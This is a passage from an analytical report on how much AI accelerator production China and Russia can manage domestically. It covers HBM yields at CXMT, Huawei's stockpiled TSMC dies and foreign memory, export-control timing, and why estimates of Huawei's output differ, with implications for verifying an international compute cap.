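In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chair of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed bonding 18 nm DRAM directly to 14 nm logic. He said this could match the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm accelerators and called the supply chain "fully home-grown" (TrendForce, 2025). The idea is attractive for China because it would replace scarce HBM with more ordinary memory.

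There is little public evidence. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, a translation of the speech, contains no test results and names no finished chip. Wei promised 85% lower energy use and 43% lower costs than "traditional architectures", without saying which ones. Tom's Hardware reports a projected speed of 120 TFLOPS at 60 watts, again without a number format, and found no evidence that such an accelerator exists.

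The comparison depends on the missing number format. If Wei meant 16-bit arithmetic, 2 TFLOPS per watt would beat the H100 and be about three times as efficient as Groq's 14 nm chip, but if Wei meant 8-bit, it would be worse than either. Tom's Hardware calculates that Nvidia's B300 is five times as efficient, but that calculation uses the B300's 4-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B300 also delivers only about 2 TFLOPS per watt.

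Even on the favourable reading, each chip would have about an eighth of an H100's speed, so it would take 824,000 of these chips to match 100,000 H100s. Wei also spoke of a computing centre capable of 10²¹ operations per second, which would need 8.3 million of the chips.

A rough calculation makes the energy claim doubtful for training. Reading a bit from HBM takes about 4 picojoules, so an H100 using its full memory bandwidth uses about 110 of its 700 watts for these reads. Eliminating that energy use would reduce the chip's power draw by about 15%, but the arithmetic would still use more energy at 14 nm than at 4 nm. Stacked memory looks more promising for decode, where extra bandwidth could make up for slower logic. However, DRAM loses its charge faster when hot, so stacking suits many small, cool chips better than a few powerful ones.

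### A state with only mature plants

Russia is in a much weaker position than China. TSMC manufactured Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors but stopped in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Mikron, the largest Russian chipmaker, works mainly at 90 to 180 nm, on wafers 20 centimetres across. In 2024, Russia announced what it called its first domestic lithography machine, which prints features of 350 nm.

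Antoine Buteau's *Compute is not a commodity* cites an estimate that leading-edge AI chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as those from trailing processes, and notes that the ratio depends on electricity prices and the chip's design. In the CSET model, that ratio compares 5 nm chips with 90 nm chips. A 90 nm wafer holds about a ninth as many transistors as a 28 nm wafer of the same size. The 83,000 wafers in the example would become roughly 780,000 at 90 nm, and Mikron would need decades to make them at a few thousand smaller wafers a month.

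Russia would need about 260,000 chips made at 90 nm to match the 1,600 H100s that would break a strict cap, and it has no HBM industry to supply them. The H100s themselves would fit in 200 servers. Smuggling those servers or renting them abroad would be a far more practical way for Russia to break the cap than making accelerators at home.

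## How much high-bandwidth memory can be made domestically?

China is better placed than Russia because it has a large memory industry. Its biggest DRAM maker, CXMT, is the world's fourth-largest supplier, with 10% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But CXMT sells almost only ordinary memory and is still learning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM probably limits the number of powerful accelerators China can build on its own more than logic does.

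### Why bandwidth sets the speed

To generate each token of an answer, the chip multiplies its data by the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. There are far too many weights to store beside the arithmetic units, so the chip must read them from memory again for each token.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. An Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights, which it needs for each token, takes 17.5 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

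Operators reduce this waste by generating answers for many users at once, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them. With about 130 users in this example, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip also keeps a cache of intermediate results for each conversation and has to read each cache separately, so more users need more memory as well as more bandwidth.

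In prefill, by contrast, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. For a 10,000-token prompt, the same chip would spend about 1.4 seconds on arithmetic and 17.5 milliseconds reading the weights from memory. Most of training works similarly.

### How memory makers build a stack

To make HBM, a plant starts with DRAM dies, etches narrow holes through each one, and fills the holes with metal. These *through-silicon vias* carry signals between the layers of the stack. They are 3 to 5 microns wide and less than 100 microns deep, according to Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025). The plant also puts microbumps on both sides of the wafer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, the tools for these two steps are the main additions when a company converts an ordinary DRAM line to HBM.

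The maker then grinds the wafers thin, cuts out the dies and stacks eight or more of them on a *base die*, which passes signals between the memory and the accelerator. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, heats the whole stack at once to join the layers and fills the gaps with epoxy. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time with a film between them. The SK Hynix method is faster and removes heat better, but thin dies are more likely to warp. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting this method, but *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes the choice as uncertain.

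Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work before stacking and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. A mature process of the same generation would normally yield 85% to 90%, but HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements.

Testing dies before stacking them matters even more for high-bandwidth memory than for logic. At a 35% yield, only about one in 4,400 eight-die stacks made from untested dies would have all eight working. Even with good dies, a single crack or failed joint can ruin a stack, so taller stacks are harder to make. If 70% of eight-die stacks survive and each extra die adds the same risk, only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive.

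### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a supply of HBM wafers can support is

accelerators = HBM wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield ÷ dies per stack ÷ stacks per accelerator

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM die. At 120 mm², a plausible size for this kind of memory, about 528 dies would fit on a wafer. With a 35% yield, 185 of them would work, enough for 23 stacks of eight, and about 16 of those stacks would work after assembly. Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT uses four such stacks, so one wafer would supply about four of these accelerators, or two Ascend 910Cs, which need eight stacks each.

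In the earlier yield example, one SMIC wafer provided the logic for 25 Ascend 950s. Their memory would require six HBM wafers. At 30,000 HBM wafers a month, CXMT could therefore supply memory for only about 5,000 of SMIC's logic wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026.

The next table shows Wang and colleagues' estimates of CXMT's capacity at the end of each year. The last column applies the formula with a 25% overall yield, as if CXMT ran at that capacity for a full year and all its HBM went into 96-gigabyte 950DTs. It leaves out packaging losses.

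| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share | 950DTs supplied per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 0.25 million |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 2.7 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 5.0 million |

Actual output in a given year would be much lower, because capacity is growing and production takes time. Epoch AI uses the same HBM wafer figures but allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 would contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was still starting far fewer than 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says allowing for the growth and the delay cuts its 2026 estimate by a factor of four, which leaves the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000.

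Those 90,000 wafers would yield about 1.5 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller company, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That would give Huawei enough for about 315,000 950DTs, or 250,000 if a fifth fail in packaging. Epoch AI's own median estimate is 240,000.

### How the forecasts have held up

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The later wafer figures imply about a quarter fewer stacks, but the number of accelerators hardly changes because a 950DT uses half as many stacks as a 910C.

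Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* cites a much higher figure from the Korean newspaper MK, which reported that CXMT planned to use 20% of its capacity, or about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. The company's filings for its stock market listing make a fast switch to HBM look unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025 and that its prospectus does not mention HBM.

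CXMT's schedule has also slipped. In autumn 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that the company had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical problems and requirements to use domestic suppliers were delaying mass production. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT then postponed HBM3 to the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 stacks reliably and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E.

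CXMT seems to have moved on to HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities. On 1 September, Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reported that the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

Reuters reported the first yield figures in late October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of the sources said that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, and that its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. This yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed for HBM3. But if the sources meant individual dies, that figure could be too high for finished stacks.

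*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November. This makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators from domestic HBM in 2026 look too high. However, Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source, so a Chinese supplier could be producing more than it admits, or Huawei could be using foreign memory.

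The four memory stacks in Huawei's 950DT together provide 4 terabytes per second, or 1 terabyte per second each. Standard HBM3 reaches only about 0.8 terabytes per second per stack, while HBM3E can reach 1.2, so Huawei needs either HBM3E or a custom design. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that is faster than the industry standard.

Other Chinese suppliers are unlikely to change the total soon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* expected XMC and its partner YMTC to be able to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but warned that stacking and packaging could limit supply. Epoch AI's figure for XMC is an assumption. According to TrendForce, JHICC makes older HBM2E on a small scale, mainly for testing and niche products.

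### How much more could a government order?

CXMT has good commercial reasons to make little HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer used for ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as one used for HBM, and ordinary memory currently earns higher margins. A government planning a breakout could override those reasons, especially since state investors own more than 30% of the company.

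If CXMT used half of its 350,000 wafers a month for HBM, the formula gives 2.9 million stacks a month at a 25% yield, enough for about 720,000 950DTs before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's capacity, but noted in 2025 that the company had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines. CXMT therefore has plenty of wafers for a surge, but would need more equipment for vias, bumps and stacking.

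CXMT could make more HBM without new DRAM lines by improving its yields. At SK Hynix's 70% yield, it would get 2.8 times as many stacks from the same wafers. Zakaria thinks the bonding problems are mostly due to inexperience, since export controls did not restrict HBM bonding equipment when he wrote.

Later generations of HBM would be harder to make. Zakaria thinks CXMT's current DRAM process can support HBM only up to HBM3, which may explain why CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3. He expects CXMT to improve the process for two more generations with DUV multipatterning, but to struggle after that without EUV. HBM4 also benefits from a base die made on an advanced logic process. China could make the base die on a DRAM process instead, but this would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. HBM4E would be difficult because of both the DRAM process and the base die.

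Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make accelerators equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s that year. This rough calculation assumes specifications for a chip that Huawei has not yet described.

A strict compute cap would require far less HBM. The 3,200 Ascend 950s that match 1,600 H100s would need 12,800 stacks. At a 25% yield, and allowing for packaging losses, CXMT could supply them from about 1,000 HBM wafers, which is about six days of production even at its estimated end-of-2025 capacity.

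### Memory supply and compute per gigabyte

Epoch AI compares the accelerators Huawei could make from domestic HBM with Nvidia's output. It divides the gap into two factors, which are how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each company pairs with a gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
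| Total compute | Nearly 200× | About 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Nvidia's lead in total compute is its lead in memory multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte, the two rows above. Its memory lead shrinks by a factor of more than six, but its lead in compute per gigabyte more than triples, so the total gap only halves. In 2026, getting more HBM is by far the best way for Huawei to catch up. By 2028, each extra gigabyte helps much less, because Nvidia can attach nine times as much computing power to it as Huawei can.

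Epoch AI describes the constraint as starting to shift from memory to chip performance. That shift concerns the main reason Huawei trails Nvidia, not the number of chips it can make. Epoch AI still assumes in its model that HBM limits the number of Ascend chips through 2028. More memory would still mean more accelerators, and each one would help a state trying to exceed a fixed cap.

Part of the change is also Huawei's choice. The planned 960DT has about twice the 8-bit speed of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96-gigabyte version. A state short of HBM could get about 50% more computing power per gigabyte by continuing to build the 96-gigabyte 950DT. That would require more logic dies, so SMIC's wafer output could become the limit instead.

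### Can LPDDR replace HBM?

LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, does not need tall stacks of dies or a base die, and CXMT already makes it in large quantities. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR uses LPDDR or something close to it, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

The lower memory bandwidth slows prefill only slightly but slows answer generation much more. In the 70-billion-weight example, the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes per second, could generate at most 23 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 for the 950DT.

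Patel and colleagues say slower memory such as LPDDR is unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for serving models on a large scale. In reinforcement learning, the model generates huge numbers of answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers takes much of the time. Epoch AI, however, thinks Huawei could use LPDDR in more of its chips if HBM stayed scarce, although those chips would suit fewer tasks.

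The 950PR's specifications support Epoch AI's view, at least for the early stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text. The chip can perform about 575 eight-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, and the H100 about 590. The 950PR has roughly half the H100's speed and bandwidth, so it should spend a similar share of its time waiting for memory. Developers have trained many frontier models on H100s. Patel and colleagues published their objection shortly before Huawei announced the 950PR, and they may have had slower LPDDR designs in mind.

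This comparison relies on peak figures, which a chip with poor software may not reach. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, but a state in a hurry would probably accept the 950PR rather than wait for HBM. For reinforcement learning, it could reserve its HBM chips for generating answers and use the 950PRs to update the weights. It could also generate answers on 950PRs in large batches, since no user is waiting for them, but the memory needed for caches would limit the batch size.

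Huawei seems willing to keep using slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the company's earlier plans, but in September 2026 Huawei added the 960PR, which would have only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. The 960PR would have twice the 950PR's 8-bit speed but only 1.5 times its bandwidth, so memory would limit its performance more often.

Using LPDDR would greatly ease the memory shortage. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which at 128 gigabytes each would need 96 million gigabytes of memory. If an ordinary DRAM wafer holds three times as much usable memory as the HBM wafer in the earlier example, this would take about 80,000 wafers, or roughly a week of CXMT's total output. At the 35% yield in that example, the logic dies would take about 30,000 of SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers, which are much scarcer.

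## How far did stockpiled foreign dies and memory carry domestic production?

Huawei sold powerful accelerators in large numbers before any Chinese company could make HBM in volume. It built them mainly from about 2.9 million TSMC logic dies and most of a Chinese stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks, which came largely from Samsung. These parts were enough for roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes that much computing power every two weeks in 2026, but the total is still about 500 times the 1,600 H100s that would break a strict cap.

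### From the 2020 cut-off to 2.9 million dies

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 on a process that used some EUV. The arrangement ended on 15 September 2020, after which TSMC needed an American licence to ship anything to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

Three years after the deadline, Huawei was still selling chips made before it. The Taipei Times (2024) reported in January 2024 that TechInsights had taken apart a new Huawei laptop and found that TSMC had made its 5 nm processor in 2020. The processor had led to speculation that SMIC had made a major advance.

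In 2023 and 2024, Huawei obtained new accelerator dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that, according to Bloomberg, did not disclose that it would resell them to Huawei. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies. CSIS's government sources said "more than 2 million", which doesn't necessarily conflict with that count.

The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes what followed. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In November, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or finer to China. Huawei already had the dies by January 2025, when the department put Sophgo on the same restricted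 list as Huawei.

### The month before the memory controls

Until the end of 2024, foreign companies could legally sell HBM to most Chinese buyers, although Huawei was under separate restrictions. Patel and colleagues report that the Commerce Department announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. They count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied to China, including 7 million between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million.

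Patel and colleagues describe the rule as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, while Bloomberg describes it as covering HBM2 and everything after it. Bloomberg's version fits the events better, because much of the stockpile was HBM2E, and buyers would have had little reason to rush to buy it if it were going to stay legal.

For 7 million stacks to ship in a month, Samsung must have finished, or nearly finished, most of them before the announcement, because HBM takes months to make. It probably had plenty to spare, since it had struggled for years to get its HBM approved for Nvidia's accelerators. But Patel and colleagues also describe the rush as lasting the whole quarter, so some of the 7 million may have shipped earlier. Epoch AI uses the same total of 13 million and also places the stockpiling in the last few months of 2024.

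Thirteen million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks would cost about $3.1 billion at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM. The TSMC dies cost about $500 million. A large company could afford both, and a government certainly could.

### What the teardown found

TechInsights completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C in August 2025. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results. TSMC had made the logic dies in the samples. The HBM2E memory came from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

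In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies, and they concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority. This is strong evidence of where those samples came from, but weaker evidence about the whole production run. Even if ten randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have made as many as a quarter of the total. The samples were also not random, and they probably came from early in the production run, when Huawei had the most foreign dies.

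Unlike the laptop processor, the TSMC dies in Huawei's 910C are unlikely to have been left over from before the 2020 deadline. Leftover stock would be consistent with Huawei's statement in October 2024 that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 restrictions, as reported by The Korea Times (2024). But in response to the 910C teardown, TSMC said the dies appeared to be the same as the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had halted manufacturing and shipments of that chip "since then". This suggests that TSMC was still making the chip in 2024.

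TSMC also repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which is consistent with it having sold dies to Sophgo without knowing where they would go. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with the companies named in American rules. Neither statement rules out sales to other companies that passed the memory on.

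Six days after the Bloomberg report, China responded by barring the investigator, TechInsights, from doing business with Chinese organisations and individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the firm and others of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan and of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. TechInsights continued its teardowns despite the ban, examining Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip two months later.

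### A reported fine and an uncertain rule

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. American export rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so Huawei's estimated $500 million of wafers could bring a $1 billion fine. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* noted that the Commerce Department had taken no official action. The department usually starts by sending a company a proposed charging letter, and the company has 30 days to respond.

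Later accounts often treat the fine as fact. Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined". In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but the letter's only source was the Reuters report about a possible fine.

TSMC had almost certainly not paid a $1 billion penalty by February 2026. That month, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing tools, agreed to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever. The disk-drive maker Seagate had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei, so a $1 billion TSMC penalty would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. No penalty against TSMC appears to have followed by late 2026.

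In January 2025, the United States also introduced the foundry due diligence rule to stop other companies from doing what Sophgo had done. Under the rule, foundries must presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they complete certain checks, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Four months later, the government announced that it would not enforce a related regulation, leaving the status of the foundry rule unclear. In an August 2026 notice from the House committee, its chairman asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied (*Moolenaar*, 2026). A new regulation tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. Foundries now have fewer ways to clear chips from unapproved designers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

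Taiwan was slower to act. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that the government was considering restrictions, but that unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not yet a crime in Taiwan.

### How many accelerators the parts could make

An Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes. A 910B has one die and four stacks, so each die needs four stacks in either product. The next table assumes that all the parts go into 910Cs and, following Epoch AI, that 80% of packages work. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei got 80% of the foreign memory and other Chinese companies got the rest.

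| Parts | Number | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| Foreign HBM, all of China | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| Foreign HBM, Huawei's share | 10.4 million stacks | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |

HBM limited production to about 1.04 million accelerators, or 820,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's share of the HBM stockpile supports fewer accelerators than the die stockpile does, even though the HBM stockpile looks larger. SMIC could make more dies, but no Chinese company could make much more HBM.

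With CSIS's lower die count, the supply of logic dies would have limited production at first. Two million dies are enough for one million 910Cs before losses. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives about 750,000 finished chips, which matches the 75% packaging yield in CSIS's report. For Huawei to use all its memory, SMIC would have had to supply the remaining dies.

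### Running down the stockpile

Epoch AI estimates how much foreign HBM Huawei had left by subtracting what it used in late 2024 and 2025. The table shows the calculation in stacks, including those lost in packages that failed.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10.4 million |
| Used to make 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used to make 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

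The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work. The remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the foreign memory instead of 80%, it would have entered 2026 with enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs. With 90%, it would have had enough for 410,000.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The 280,000 accelerators would provide about a quarter of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. Smuggled HBM may have allowed Huawei to make another 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, but Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling "highly speculative".

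Huawei used up its TSMC dies at a similar pace. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. At an 80% packaging yield, these accelerators would have required 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have met that whole requirement, although SMIC made some of the dies used. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

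Using up the old memory therefore requires new logic dies. With smuggled memory included, Huawei makes 430,000 910Cs in 2026 in Epoch AI's model, which requires nearly 1.1 million dies. SMIC would have to supply at least 600,000 dies over the three years. At the 14 working dies per wafer in the earlier yield example, it would need more than 40,000 wafers, all used for an older design with poor yields.

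### How the stockpile distorted forecasts

While the foreign parts lasted, Huawei's sales were a poor guide to what China could make on its own. In its December 2025 letter, the House committee criticised a decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. The committee cited a Bloomberg report that the decision took into account estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, several times what Epoch AI's model allows.

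Both figures may be reasonable answers to different questions. Patel and colleagues calculated that China's advanced logic plants could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei had unlimited HBM. With only domestic HBM, they expected about 300,000 at most. An official who counted logic capacity and assumed the memory supply would continue could arrive at a few million.

Patel and colleagues made a mistake in the other direction. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and Huawei's production to fall in 2026. Epoch AI instead estimates that production will nearly double, from 800,000 to 1.5 million accelerators, although the number with HBM will barely change. The growth comes from 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which do not need HBM.

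### Why the old memory does not fit the new chip

Huawei can't simply put the remaining HBM2E into its newer 950DT. The smaller version of that accelerator uses four 24-gigabyte stacks, and the stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so four of them would provide 64 gigabytes instead of 96.

The loss of bandwidth would be even worse. Eight old stacks give the 910C a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, or 0.4 each. Four would give a 950DT only 1.6 terabytes per second, instead of the 4 it needs. That chip would have the same bandwidth as a 950PR and half its memory, so Huawei would be using scarce HBM to make a worse product. HBM generations also differ in voltage and in how they divide data into channels, and designers usually build a logic die's memory circuits for a particular generation.

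Huawei could design a new package with eight old stacks around a pair of 950 dies, but this would take time. The 2.8 million stacks would be enough for no more of these packages than of 910Cs, and each package would do less 16-bit arithmetic than a 910C. The redesign might still make sense if SMIC's wafers were the main constraint, because the 950's smaller dies have better yields.

Stockpiled parts therefore tie a maker to the products that can use them. The memory may still work perfectly after several years, but Huawei can use it only if it keeps making compatible dies. The 910C also lacks FP8 hardware, which matters more as developers train and run models in shorter number formats. This obsolescence matters less to a state trying to exceed a fixed compute cap, since an old accelerator performs as many operations as it did when new.

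### What advance warning is worth

Buyers knew well before December 2024 that HBM controls were coming. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes CSIS's account that the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts the warning at nearly six months. Even the period from August to the compliance deadline was long enough for memory makers to produce more stacks and buyers to arrange payment.

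The 7 million stacks from the final gap show how much such a delay can matter. If Huawei got 80% of them, it had enough for 560,000 working 910Cs, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM in 2026 is enough for about 120,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, China would need more than three and a half years to replace Huawei's share of that one month of imports.

A stockpile becomes less useful as domestic production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents from domestic HBM in 2028, so the same imports would then equal only about five months of output.

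Announcing an export control before it takes effect encourages sellers as well as buyers to trade quickly. Samsung had memory that its preferred customers did not want, and it would soon lose one of its remaining markets. Chinese chipmakers have used similar delays between announcement and effect to buy years' worth of manufacturing tools. Governments can reduce the rush by putting a control into effect the day they announce it, but this helps less if the plan has already leaked.

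Negotiations for a compute cap would probably give far more warning, because governments would have to discuss the limit for months or years, often in public. Each could buy parts during that time in case the others did the same. The parties could agree to count purchases from the start of talks, but they would need reliable records from a period without inspections.

### A reserve and breakout time

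Huawei used its foreign parts almost as quickly as it could. A state planning a breakout might store some instead. It would have less computing power in the meantime, but could produce accelerators much faster once it decided to act.

Suppose a state wants 360,000 accelerators. It has ample logic dies and can package 60,000 accelerators a month, but it makes enough HBM for only 20,000 a month, about the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Without a stockpile of HBM, it needs 18 months. If it has stockpiled enough HBM for 240,000 accelerators, it needs domestic HBM for only the other 120,000 and finishes in six months.

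A larger reserve of memory would not help, because packaging 360,000 accelerators would still take six months. A reserve of logic dies alone would leave breakout time at 18 months. Storing finished accelerators would avoid both delays, but the state would still have to install and connect them, and they are bulkier and easier to recognise than loose parts.

A state could exceed a strict cap with a much smaller reserve. About 2,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to 1,600 H100s. At an 80% packaging yield, making them would take about 5,000 logic dies and 20,000 HBM stacks, less than 0.2% of each stockpile. A stack is roughly 11 by 10 millimetres and 0.7 millimetres thick, so 20,000 would fill less than two litres without their protective trays. A state could therefore declare 99.8% of its foreign memory and still have enough left to exceed the cap.

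## How many accelerators has China produced, and why do the estimates differ?

Estimates of how many Ascend accelerators Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In September, Patel and colleagues put the figure at 805,000. In December, McGuire used 400,000 as a median case and 800,000 as a high one. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

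| Estimate | Date | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | – | Up to 200,000 | – | – | Official assessment of capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – | Supply of dies and HBM; only domestic HBM in 2026 |
| McGuire, median | December 2025 | – | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | High end of the public estimates he cites, then assumed growth |
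| McGuire, high | December 2025 | – | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | Double the median case |
| IDC | 2026 | – | 812,000 | – | – | Cards shipped in China |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Model of each source of memory |

### Domestic dies or all dies

The Commerce Department seems to have counted only what Huawei could make without TSMC. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". The higher figures include accelerators with stockpiled TSMC dies. The department presumably required only the logic dies to be domestic, because a count that also required domestic HBM would have been close to zero.

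This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies, because each 910C has two. The department's estimate of 200,000 accelerators would require about 500,000 dies if they were all 910Cs, allowing for packaging losses. The two estimates of SMIC's output therefore differ by a factor of five.

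### A forecast for the wrong year

McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators, because of the HBM shortage. Unless he had another publication in mind, he misread the article by Patel and colleagues, which gives 805,000 accelerators for 2025 and forecasts 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The 1.5 million also appears to be the total number of 910C and 910B accelerators that Huawei could have made from SMIC's dies, rather than the number of dies.

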